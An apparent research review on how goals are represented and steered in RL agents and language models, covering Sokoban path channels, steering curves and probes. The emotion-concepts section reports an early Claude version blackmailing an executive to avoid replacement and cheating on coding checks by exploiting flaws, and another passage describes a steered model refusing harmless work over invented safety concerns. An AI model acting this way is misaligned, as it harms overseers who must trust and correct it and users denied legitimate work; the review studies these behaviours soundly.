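Gating also makes it harder to say how the offset works. Suppose a channel has the value −10 in each of four arms, one per item. After the agent collects the blue key, the blue arm goes to 0 and the average rises to −7.5. Adding 2.5 everywhere at the start of the game produces the same average but leaves every arm at −7.5, so the blue arm is still marked as clearly as the others. An offset can thus match the average of a later stage without matching its map. If the agent goes to the green key anyway, either the later layers respond to the overall level as well as to the map, or the offset works through a route that the network doesn't normally use. The researchers say they cannot rule out the second possibility.

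In another test, setting one channel at a single place to different values drew the agent to different items. Most of the values that worked lay beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's ordinary activations. Features from a sparse autoencoder behaved the same way. Zeroing is better evidence about normal behaviour because zero is an ordinary value, although it is unusual for three "finished" arms to still contain their items.

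These results all come from one game and one reduced network, and mostly from one saved copy of that network. The gating pattern also appeared in copies saved at other points in training, but the roles of particular channels changed over training.

### Routes for boxes

In Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Every target must be filled, and *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes giving the agent a different goal as infeasible in this game. So the competition is between plans, which differ in the route a box takes and the target it goes to.

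Researchers have mostly studied one network design for this game. It has three layers, runs through all three layers three times before each move, and carries its activations over to the next move. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), later published as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues give the most detailed account of how it chooses. They inspected all 96 channels of one such network and classed 59 as path channels. A high value at some square in a "push right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from there, and a row of such squares makes up a route.

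The network depends on its memory of these routes. When the researchers replaced the remembered values in the path channels with values computed from the previous picture alone, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

Plans that cross the same square compete only if both are for the near future. If one box has to go right from a square now and another has to go down from it later, the network stores the second push in a long-term channel, which covers moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. Meanwhile, the short-term channel for "right" inhibits the short-term channel for "down", keeping it near zero. Once the first push is over, the inhibition ends and "down" moves into its short-term channel.

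### How a plan grows and dies

The network extends routes using kernels, which are small grids of weights that compute each square's new value from that square and its neighbours. A high value for "push right" at one square raises the value for "push right" at the next. Other kernels add turns, but their weights are much smaller, so the network tends to extend a route straight ahead until something stops it. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and a plan is complete when the two ends meet.

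A wall produces negative activation, and the same kernels carry it back along the route. Taufeeque and colleagues show this on a large level where a route grows upwards from a junction, turns right and runs into a wall. The negative values travel back towards the junction and weaken the upward route until an alternative can take over. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network kept the route and extended it through the wall.

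The researchers repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which a square's plan activation had dropped by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square went negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but only 48.9% for the short-term ones. They think the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels have other functions too, including in the competition between routes.

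Plans also fade with distance. The network was trained on 10 by 10 grids, and on much larger ones its planned routes fade out after 10 to 15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights of the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network could solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, up from 15 by 15. On a 40 by 40 level, multiplying the weights by 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

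A rough calculation suggests why the useful range is so narrow. Suppose each square passes on 80% of its signal, so 4% remains after 15 squares. If the weights are 1.2 times as large, each square passes on 96%, and 54% remains. At 1.4 times, each square passes on 112%, and the signal becomes more than five times as strong over the same distance. A bad route would then strengthen as it grew, making it very hard to abandon. The real network limits how large its activations can get, but the same change from a fading signal to a growing one could explain the failure.

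### How one route eliminates another

Taufeeque and colleagues find a winner-take-all step. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, while each channel reinforces itself. To isolate this step, they built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. At first, "down" and "right" had similar activations on the box's square. By the end of the second move's computation, "down" was dominant and the activation for "right" had collapsed. The tie breaks towards "down" because its self-reinforcement is slightly stronger. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

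Suppose two directions compete, and in each round a direction's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus half of its rival's old value, with values kept between 0 and 1. Even a slight lead then grows until the leader is at 1 and its rival is at 0.

| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |

The lead doubles every round until one value reaches the limit. If the values had started at 0.60 and 0.40, "down" would have won after three rounds instead of six, but its final value would still have been 1. A researcher who reads the activations after round 6 can therefore tell which route won, but not whether the contest was close. If the agent had to move after round 2, the two values would still be nearly equal.

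Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained probes on the same network and could lock it into one of two equally good plans by editing its activations. But they found no sign that it held two plans at once, or that anything like a value decided between them. The later work found both the coexisting plans and the value-like quantity by examining individual channels and the weights between them. It also found winner-take-all connections in four more networks trained from different random starting points, although the pattern was less clear in some than in others.

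They also traced the step back through training. Their index is the self-reinforcement weight minus the weight between rival directions, divided by the sum of the two weights' absolute sizes. It goes from −1 to +1 at around 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the way through training, which they call a rapid transition. The index exaggerates the speed of this change. If self-reinforcement is −0.01 and the weight between rivals is 0.01, the index is −1. If the two weights swap signs, it is +1, although each has moved by only 0.02. The weights kept growing long afterwards, so the competition probably grew stronger gradually.

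### What the stronger signal measures

The agent follows the route with the strongest activation, but that activation doesn't reflect the route's length, even though the agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training. Activation is therefore an incomplete measure of a route's worth to the agent, although Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a value function, a part of an agent that estimates how good each option is.

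The network usually takes the shorter route, because routes grow a few squares at a time and a short one tends to connect first. To separate the effect of length from that of connecting first, the researchers started the network with two partial routes already in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. Both reached the target, but the longer one arrived in a straight line with a higher activation, and it won. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the shorter route won. In ordinary play, this can look like a preference for short routes, even though length itself doesn't decide which route wins.

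Taufeeque and colleagues also report that changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, sometimes changes which plan the network picks, in ways that don't correspond to the best plan. They can't yet explain this. Winner-take-all competition would make such changes likely when two routes start out almost equal, because it amplifies small differences.

### When a better plan arrives late

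When plans compete inside an agent, the outcome can depend on when the agent has to act. Bush and colleagues designed levels with one box and target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at the far end. The agent initially plans to push the near box onto the near target, which would permanently block the corridor. If the researchers make it stand still for a few steps, it plans a route backward from the far end of the corridor to the entrance, and this replaces the original plan. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three steps of waiting to do so when it was 14 squares long.

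*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares plans in four other Sokoban networks with memory. The shallower networks did less planning in each update but seemed to make up for it by continuing to plan across moves, and all four solved nearly the same share of puzzles. A reading of an agent's plan on its first move could therefore differ quite a lot from one taken a few moves later.

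Bush and colleagues also changed the walls in the middle of a run. In their examples, when a new wall blocked the planned route, the agent found another. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three of five examples and kept its old plan in the other two. Winner-take-all competition would account for this difference. A blocked route would collect negative activation and collapse, while a route that was still open but now second best would keep suppressing the shorter one. Five hand-picked examples can't establish that, but they suggest that a plan's current strength depends partly on having won earlier.

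### How hard to push a plan

To test whether plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues tried to make their agent take a longer route than necessary. They built 200 levels with a long and a short route for the agent and another 200 with a long and a short route for a box. They used the probes' weights as steering vectors, adding the vector for "never" on the short route and the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one.

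At the vectors' original size, the agent took the long path in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the edited layer. For box routes, the figure was 56% in the first layer, 73% in the second and 81% in the third. Random vectors of similar size worked in about 30% of levels in most cases, though results varied widely.

The researchers then varied the strength of the editing vectors, and success was highest at intermediate strengths. Editing more squares along the long route increased success at low strengths and reduced it at high ones. Their explanation is that an edit that is too weak doesn't change the plan, while one that is too strong pushes the activations outside the range that occurred in training.

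This response curve rises and then falls, but we can infer little from it about how strongly the agent favours the long route, because an attempt counts as a success only if the agent goes the long way and then solves the whole puzzle. A strong edit might make the agent take the long route every time, yet its attempts would still count as failures if the edit ruined the rest of its play.

Without the "never" vectors, which weaken the rival plan, success fell in both kinds of level, but much more for the agent's own path than for box routes. Bush and colleagues infer that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding squares. Winner-take-all inhibition might also help explain the difference, since strengthening one direction for a box would automatically weaken the others.

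In the 2024 study, adding a fixed amount of a probe's vector made the agent move at random. The researchers switched to an adaptive edit, which adds just enough to bring the probe's reading up to a chosen level. If the chosen level is 5 and the reading is 3, the edit raises it by 2, and if the reading is already 6, the edit does nothing. This keeps the disturbance small, but the size of the edit differs from square to square, so a curve of behaviour against the chosen level isn't the same as a curve against the size of the edit.

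### Where the number becomes a choice

In the Sokoban network, a difference of degree between plans becomes a choice in the short-term path channels, before the network computes any probabilities for its next move. Later channels extract the next move from the winning plan and pass it to the output. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to force a different move in 10,000 situations by editing various channels. They succeeded in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and in about 99% with the channels that hold the next move. Edits to the next-move channels come after the competition, so there is no rival plan to overcome.

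Nobody has found the corresponding step in the Heist network. Probes identified the current target with 96.6% accuracy from the second layer and 99.3% from the third, but only 76.8% from the layer just before the last. That layer best predicted the direction of movement, at 67.3%. So the network seems to select a target first and then compute the direction. This narrows the search for the step, but the probes don't show whether the choice between keys is abrupt in any one layer.

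The Heist and Sokoban networks should also respond differently to the same edit. Adding an equal amount to every activation redirected the Heist agent, so its choice depends on the absolute level. In the winner-take-all example above, adding 0.1 to both "down" and "right" leaves "down" ahead by 0.02, so it still wins. If the Sokoban network works like the example, raising all four directions equally at a square should rarely change the route, but a much smaller change to one direction could change it when two are nearly tied.

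## Do language model agents respond by degrees to their internal states?

The Heist agent goes for one key and the Sokoban agent follows one route, so an observer sees only which option each agent chose. A language model agent also picks one option, but it reads its options as text. A researcher can therefore add a penalty to an option, change the penalty in small steps and find when the agent changes its choice. Such experiments show that an abrupt choice can depend on a signal that acts by degrees.

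### The price at which a choice flips

Fan and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B choose between 50 tokens (the game's currency) for certain and a 50% chance of winning a prize, which ranged from 10 to 180 tokens. The switching point is the prize at which the model gambles half the time. A 50% chance of 100 tokens is worth 50 on average, so an agent that simply maximised its average winnings would switch at 100. The unsteered model switched at about 125, which means it was risk-averse. In a separate set of runs on different software, it switched at about 100.

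The researchers took their steering vector from a probe trained to distinguish the unsteered model's gambles from its safe choices. They then chose target switching points and searched for the steering strength that would produce each one. Steering towards gambling lowered the switching point, and steering away raised it. They could set it anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens.

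That accuracy is good evidence that the influence is graded. If the switching point had jumped from 120 to 60 at some strength, no strength would have put it at 90.

A made-up example shows how this fits with yes-or-no choices. Suppose each extra token of prize raises the log-odds of gambling by 0.2, each unit of steering raises them by 5, and the unsteered model switches to gambling at a prize of 125 tokens.

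| Steering strength | Gambles for 75 | Gambles for 100 | Gambles for 125 | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 50% | 125 |
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 99% | 100 |
| 2 | 50% | 99% | 100% | 75 |

When the prize is 100, two units of steering take the model from almost never gambling to almost always gambling, while the switching point falls steadily by 25 tokens per unit. A researcher who tested only a prize of 40 would see almost no effect at either strength, even though two units of steering lower the switching point by 50 tokens. The single-objective agent at the fork also switched abruptly between choices while its limit moved steadily.

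The switching point also measures steering's effect in tokens. This partly makes up for the fact that wanting has no natural unit, because two networks with very different activations can still face the same gamble.

In a second game, another player has 100 tokens and offers the agent some of them. If the agent accepts, it keeps the offered tokens, and if it rejects, both players get nothing. Without steering, the model began to accept at about 30 tokens. By steering with a probe trained on acceptances and rejections, Fan and colleagues moved this threshold between 30 and 60 tokens, though increasing the steering had less and less effect at extreme strengths.

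Changing the instructions had less predictable effects on gambling. Telling the agents that they were "barely" inclined to take risks had no effect, while telling them that they were "slightly" inclined to do so made them gamble for prizes of only 20 to 25 tokens. By contrast, strengthening two risk-related features from a sparse autoencoder moved the switching point to about 75 tokens at one strength and 65 to 70 at a slightly higher one. Prompts can also work by degrees. With six worked examples of the offer game in the prompt, the acceptance threshold fell from about 40 to about 10 tokens as more of the examples showed acceptance, but the same method barely moved the switching point for gambling.

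### What the risk vector may be changing

A switching point of 30 is hard to explain as an ordinary taste for risk, because an agent that gambles for 40 tokens gets less than the safe 50 even if it wins. Steering might instead make the model favour whichever option is labelled "Risky Option", or treat a small prize as if it were large.

The second explanation is plausible because of how Fan and colleagues trained the probe. The prize varied from run to run, and the unsteered model gambled mostly when the prize was large. A direction that separates gambles from safe choices could therefore partly encode the size of the prize. Training the probe only on runs with the same prize would remove this problem. That prize would need to be near the switching point, so that the model gambles in some runs and not in others.

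The offer game has a similar weakness. Fan and colleagues treat accepting as altruistic, but a selfish agent would also accept any positive offer, because rejecting it leaves the agent with nothing. In both games, the evidence that the signal's influence is graded is stronger than the evidence about what the signal represents.

### A signal for which task to do

Preferences between tasks are closer to an agent's objectives than a taste for gambling is. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and recorded which one it chose to complete. The pool of 6,000 tasks included maths problems, everyday questions and harmful requests. They used these choices to calculate a score for each task, then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations as it finished reading a task. Predicted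 and actual scores correlated at 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on topics excluded from training.

The probe's reading also changed when the model's preferences did. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and across many such prompts, changes in the probe's reading correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. When the researchers told the model to play an evil character and supplied answers to harmful and harmless requests, the probe rated the harmful ones higher, the opposite of its usual ranking. A probe trained on a separate model that only encodes text kept the usual ranking, which suggests that the first probe was detecting more than a task's subject matter.

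To test whether the signal affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the typical size of the activations. As the strength increased from −0.06 to 0.06, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99.

If the log-odds changed at a constant rate over that range, a strength of 0.01 would give a probability of about 68% and 0.02 would give 82%. *Why Steering Works* (2026) finds that the log-odds of a preference are roughly linear in steering strength until the steering becomes too strong. But Gilg and colleagues' curve combines 150 pairs of tasks, so, as with the 100 forks, it could hide an abrupt switch on each pair.

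Steering only one task produced a pattern much like that of the cheese vector. When both tasks were harmless, steering one down could make the model reliably choose the other, but steering one up had little effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the signal saturates because the model already values most harmless tasks highly. When at least one task was harmful, steering up and steering down had similar effects. When the model was playing the evil character, steering a harmless task up raised the probability of choosing it above 70%. The point at which the signal saturates therefore seems to depend on how much the model values the task before steering.

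When the model had a single request and no alternative, steering it either way along the same direction led it to refuse work. At a steering strength of −0.05, it refused harmless requests because of safety problems it had made up. With no steering, it cooperated. At 0.05, it turned down work as beneath it and rated its willingness at 12 out of 10. A plot of completed requests against steering strength would rise and then fall, although the model's attitude seems to shift the same way throughout.

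### Emotion concepts and preferences

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have steered a different sort of internal state. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, starting at the 50th word or word fragment, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the mean across all emotions from each average. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text, because these could reflect something other than emotion.

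The resulting vectors respond to how serious a situation is. The researchers varied only the dose in messages to the model from a user who had taken the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, activation increased along the "afraid" vector and decreased along the "calm" vector. In a similar message, early layers showed no clear difference between 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams, but later layers showed a large one. The cheese agent's network was similarly divided, with later layers adjusting for distance.

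This shows that the encoding is graded. To test its influence on preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, then converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher it tended to score (a correlation of 0.71). Activities that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.74).

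They then steered half of the activities with one vector at a time and left the others unsteered. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if only one of two equally preferred activities were steered, the model would choose it 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Both changes are small compared with the gap of almost 1,900 points between being trusted and helping with fraud.

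The researchers tested 35 vectors, and those whose activation best predicted the model's preferences also shifted preferences the most when used for steering. But they steered at only one strength, so the test doesn't show how preferences change as steering gets stronger. For each pair, they recorded only which answer was more probable, so a gradual rise in a score could hide abrupt flips between answers. The model also only stated its preferences and did not carry out the activities.

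### Desperation and how far an agent will go

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes one set of scenarios in which the model was an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The released version rarely does so.

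The second test gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, though it could pass the automated checks by exploiting a flaw in them. Activation along the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating and fell once its cheating solution passed. As in the first test, the researchers varied the steering strength, and steering with "desperate" increased cheating while steering with "calm" reduced it.

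Moderate steering with the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair, so it no longer had a secret to threaten to reveal. A plot of blackmail alone would therefore rise and then fall, like the curve for "walk", even if hostile use of the secret kept increasing.

The model's target was to avoid replacement in one test and to pass in the other, and blackmail and cheating were ways to reach those targets. The "desperate" vector represents an emotion concept rather than a target, but it seems to affect which methods the model will use to reach one, which is part of how hard an agent pursues it. A researcher who measured only the signal for the target could therefore underestimate what the agent would do. Two agents might represent "avoid being replaced" equally strongly, yet only the one with the higher "desperate" reading might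 turn to blackmail.

Goldenberg (2026) argues in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the comparison with emotions is only partly justified. In animals and people, an emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas the representations in Claude affect its output without that wider reorganisation. This is one reason not to treat the "desperate" vector as a general level of drive. Another is that its activation is short-lived and doesn't always concern the agent. In the blackmail scenario, for example, the vector was also active when the model read the executive's email begging a colleague to keep quiet.

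The blackmail rates are averages over several scenarios, so they too could look gradual even if behaviour switches abruptly within each scenario. A smaller case study, *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, avoids part of this problem by running the same prompt repeatedly. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in about two thirds of those runs. Steering it from "calm" towards "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering the other way made it less common. The choice to blackmail could also be read from the model's activations, but steering along the direction that represented this choice did not control it.

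### A goal that probes can read

Avoiding replacement and passing tests are goals that a researcher has to infer from the situation. In Arghal and colleagues' grid task, the prompt states the goal. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, receives each grid as text symbols, and the grids range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

The model encodes only an approximate map of the grid. A non-linear probe correctly classified about 70% of squares, and up to 76% on one grid size, where a linear probe classified only 39% correctly. The non-linear probe often marked several squares around the true goal as the goal, but the square it rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids.

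They then checked the model's moves against this decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5% made sense on it. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, so many of the model's mistakes may come from an imprecise representation of where things are. But the probe makes mistakes too. The moves usually fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, so the decoded map cannot be exactly what the model was acting on.

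The researchers also tried to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. Before the model had reasoned about the grid, they predicted the first move correctly 42% of the time and the first five in a row 7% of the time. Guessing would give 25% and 0.1%. After the model had reasoned, their accuracy on the first move rose to 66%, but they became worse at predicting five or more moves in a row. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell from 75% to 60%. As the model settles on a move, its activations seem to hold less information about the surroundings and the rest of the route.

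These results concern where the goal is and how to reach it. None of the probes measured how much weight the model gave the goal, and the prompt gave the goal the same importance in every run. The distance probe came closest to measuring that weight, but it was typically off by about three steps.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the information controlled the model's moves by replacing activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but replacing them at every layer always did. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 attempts, so the replacement itself did not disrupt the model.

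This looks like a switch, but the researchers replaced either one layer or all of them. Replacing a quarter, then half, then three quarters of the layers would show whether the move changes at a particular point. Even then, the result could reflect how many copies of the old information remained in the network rather than how strongly the goal attracts the model.

### When a readable signal is a poor control

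Gilg and colleagues found the same gap between reading and steering. Their probe worked even better on the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B than on Gemma, with a correlation of 0.95. But when they steered Qwen along the probe's direction, the probability of choosing a task changed by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Raising the steering strength up to fortyfold barely increased this effect.

One possible cause is the angle of the push. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a probe's direction with the difference between average activations, the usual kind of steering vector. It assumes that behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along this difference. For a push along the probe's direction, that fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so a cosine of 0.25 means only a quarter of the push has an effect.

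In the models the paper tests, the cosine between a probe's direction and the usual vector is 0.25 to 0.46, and the probe's direction can be pushed 1.3 to 1.5 times as far before it does the same damage elsewhere. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate that the probe's direction has about a third to two thirds of the usual vector's effect. The estimate matches the shape of the measured results well, though it is too low in two places.

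An effect this much weaker wouldn't explain Qwen's near-total lack of response. Gilg and colleagues suspect the cause is Qwen's design, in which each word passes through only some parts of the network. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yap steered tool use in a model of the same general type. The Qwen test was also small, with only ten pairs of tasks.

### Has steering changed the aim or only the output?

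Steering might change how a model writes, or make it less competent, without changing what it is trying to do. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), for example, researchers gave a model conflicting instructions about tense and steered it towards one of them. At high strength, the model's reply passed an automatic check on tense but no longer answered the question. A response curve based on that check would have counted the reply as a success.

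A check based on word lists has a similar weakness. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), steering a small model towards acknowledging what a user had shared, instead of offering feedback, raised the success rate from 65% to 82% and then 98% at three evenly spaced strengths. This rise is weak evidence of a graded response, because the score depends on whether the reply contains phrases that offer feedback, and a model that simply avoided those phrases would also do well. The experiment also concerns the user's aim, not the model's own.

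Loss of competence can be just as hard to detect. Yap measured breakdown by the share of scenarios in which the agent called no tools. At strengths above 5, the agent made no tool calls when steered with one of the vectors. But the unsteered agent also made none in 38% of scenarios, so a lack of tool calls could mean either collapse or ordinary caution. Yap describes the response to the tool-use vector as a phase transition, because at strength 3 the agent's formatting became unstable and it then began to make many more calls, averaging 4.26 per scenario. The main tests used only strengths 1, 2 and 3, too few to confirm a threshold.

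The experiment on task choice has better controls. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Reversing the steering reversed the choice, whereas damage should depend mainly on the size of the push and not its sign. A confused model might always pick the first task, but the researchers presented every pair in both orders. They also had another model check whether the responses were coherent, and kept to strengths at which they were. (They settled on the upper limit after seeing the results, so the exact range is less certain than the effect.)

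Across six characters the model was prompted to play, steering moved the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average. The evil character chose whichever task the researchers had steered towards, including harmless ones. If steering merely strengthened the style the prompt asked for, this character should have become keener on harmful tasks.

The gambling experiment has a built-in control, since a steered model that still switches at a definite prize must still be using the numbers. If steering had only made the model unable to use them, it would have gambled equally often at every prize, and there would have been no switching point to move. The control doesn't rule out a change in how the model processes the numbers.

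The cheating experiment provides the clearest evidence against the worry about style, because steering sometimes changed the model's actions without a matching change in tone. When the researchers steered away from "calm", the model cheated amid outbursts in capital letters. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some runs the model's reasoning stayed composed and methodical, with no emotional language.

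The missing experiment would steer a language model agent's target at several strengths while the agent pursues it over many steps. The useless key in Arghal and colleagues' grids would be a suitable target. A researcher could place the key one step off the shortest route, then two steps, then three, and steer with a vector for the key at each distance. The longest detour the agent makes in half of its runs would be a switching point measured in steps. Comparing this with the longest detour the agent makes when the prompt tells it to collect the key would help distinguish a weak pull toward the key from poor navigation.

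## Can the strength of a goal representation predict how hard an agent will try?

If the ball signal is 3 when the agent reaches a fork, we also need to know the response curve at that fork and what else attracts the agent there to predict how likely it is to go for the ball. To predict whether it will reach the ball, we also need to know how well it can find the way.

### From a reading to a probability

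If the influence is graded and follows the S-shaped curve described earlier, the forecast for a single choice is

P(pursuit) = σ(*a*(*s* − *m*)),

where *s* is the reading, *m* is the midpoint and *a* is the slope on the log-odds scale. (This is the earlier formula, σ(*a·s* + *b*), with *b* written as −*a·m*.) Competing pulls move the midpoint. With a slope of 1, anything on the other path that subtracts 4 from the log-odds of going for the ball raises the midpoint by 4. Here are three forks, all with a slope of 1:

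| What lies on the other path | Midpoint | Pursuit at a reading of 3 | Pursuit at a reading of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of interest | 0 | 95% | 98% |
| A mild attraction | 3 | 50% | 73% |
| A strong attraction | 7 | 2% | 5% |

At the same reading, the agent is almost certain to pursue the goal at the first fork and very unlikely to at the third. One more unit of signal raises the probability of pursuit by 23 percentage points at the second fork but by only about 3 at the others, although it multiplies the odds by 2.7 at all three. A small rise in signal therefore affects a single choice most when the reading is close to that fork's midpoint.

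The reading must also vary enough across ordinary mazes to be useful for forecasting. If it stayed between 2.8 and 3.2, the forecast at the second fork would stay between 45% and 55%, and always forecasting 50% would be almost as accurate.

Even a perfect curve gives only the chance that the agent chooses the ball. An agent with a poor internal map of its surroundings, like the one Arghal and colleagues tested, can try hard to reach the ball and still fail.

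### Why a low reading can go with strong pursuit

One reason is that a weak signal is enough when nothing opposes it, as at the first fork in the table. Another is that a probe may cover only some of the places where the network holds the information, as with the maze agent's eleven cheese channels.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found this kind of redundancy in a language model that writes code. Each prompt listed two to four small jobs, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and the model wrote code for them in order. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one, and the researchers found 122 whose outputs carried the next job. When they copied these outputs into a program in a different programming language, the model usually began the same job in that language's syntax.

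They then restricted the 122 heads to reading only the first token (a word or word fragment) of the text. The model still did the next job about as well as before, and its performance fell sharply only when they restricted a broader set of 250 heads in the same way. In the reverse test, they let the 122 heads read the job's description but blocked nearly all the other heads in the later layers from reading it, and the model still performed well. The 122 heads are therefore sufficient but not necessary. In the first test, a monitor attached to those heads would presumably have detected little trace of the job, even though the model completed it.

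These heads can help forecast what the model will do, though not how hard it will try. Sen Sharma and colleagues added the heads' outputs to a separate run of the same model and asked it to describe the operation. Three tokens before the code for a job began, the description matched the coming code more than 90% of the time, counting partial matches.

Other researchers have forecast how strongly a model will show a trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions in activation space for monitoring and controlling character traits. According to a forum post on the same research, how strongly a set of training texts activates these directions is a good predictor of which traits a model will acquire from training on it. This forecasts a model's general tendencies after training. To forecast a particular choice, a researcher still needs a response curve for the setting in which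 the model makes it.

### Does a curve measured in chat hold for an agent?

Pinto's comparison of steering in chat and in agents also shows whether the midpoint stays the same. In the agent setting, software around the model had it reason, call dummy tools with fixed results and continue over several turns. In some of the tests, steering added a behaviour, namely refusing requests. Leaving out the case whose outputs collapsed, these tests gave the following midpoints:

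| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | +21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −37% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | no clear change |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% |

The vectors still worked in agents, but the strength needed to reach half of the full effect changed. It rose for Llama and fell sharply for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma. The maximum effect, estimated from the fitted curves, was almost the same in both settings.

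Assuming a slope of 1 and a reading of 5, Llama's chat midpoint gives a probability of σ(5 − 4.84), or 0.54, and its agent midpoint gives σ(5 − 5.85), or 0.30. A forecaster who used the chat curve to predict the agent's behaviour would therefore overestimate how often it occurs. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose midpoints are further apart, assuming a gentler slope of 0.2 and a reading of 25 gives 0.17 in chat and 0.71 as an agent.

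The shift would be easy to correct for if something measurable in advance predicted it. Activation size is one candidate, but it predicts the wrong direction for Llama. A fixed push should have more effect on smaller activations, and Pinto found that activations were about 10% to 15% smaller in the agent setting in every case tested. That should have lowered every midpoint, but Llama's rose.

Pinto also built a predictor from other measurements of the models and, before testing Gemma-3-12B, registered a forecast that its midpoint would rise when it acted as an agent, by a larger normalised amount than any other model's. The midpoint fell instead. The measurement behind the forecast had ranked the earlier models perfectly, but there were only four of them at first and then five, and a random ordering of four models has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect.

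The evidence that midpoints can move in either direction is weaker than the table suggests. Only Llama's rose, and when Pinto applied a stricter rule that excluded the strongest doses, the uncertainty interval for that rise just included zero. The chat prompt also included an instruction to comply that the agent prompt lacked, so part of any shift may come from the wording rather than the agent setting. In three of the five cases tested, the curves changed shape as well as position, so correcting only the midpoint would still leave the rest of the curve somewhat wrong.

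The study has two further limits as a basis for forecasts about goals. Pinto varied the strength of an added vector, whereas a monitor would read a signal that the model produced itself. The worked example treats the two as interchangeable, which is true only if they affect later layers in the same way. The curves also pool many requests, so each request could still behave like a switch, as with the 100 forks.

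### Measuring pursuit from behaviour

Testing a forecast of how hard an agent will try requires a measure of how hard it did try. One approach models the agent as following a soft-optimal policy, which favours better actions without always taking the best one. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(β·value), where an action's value is roughly the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. The number β expresses how consistently the agent favours better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. This is the softmax function again, with values in place of logits and β equal to 1 divided by the temperature. With two options, the log-odds of choosing the better one are β times the difference in value.

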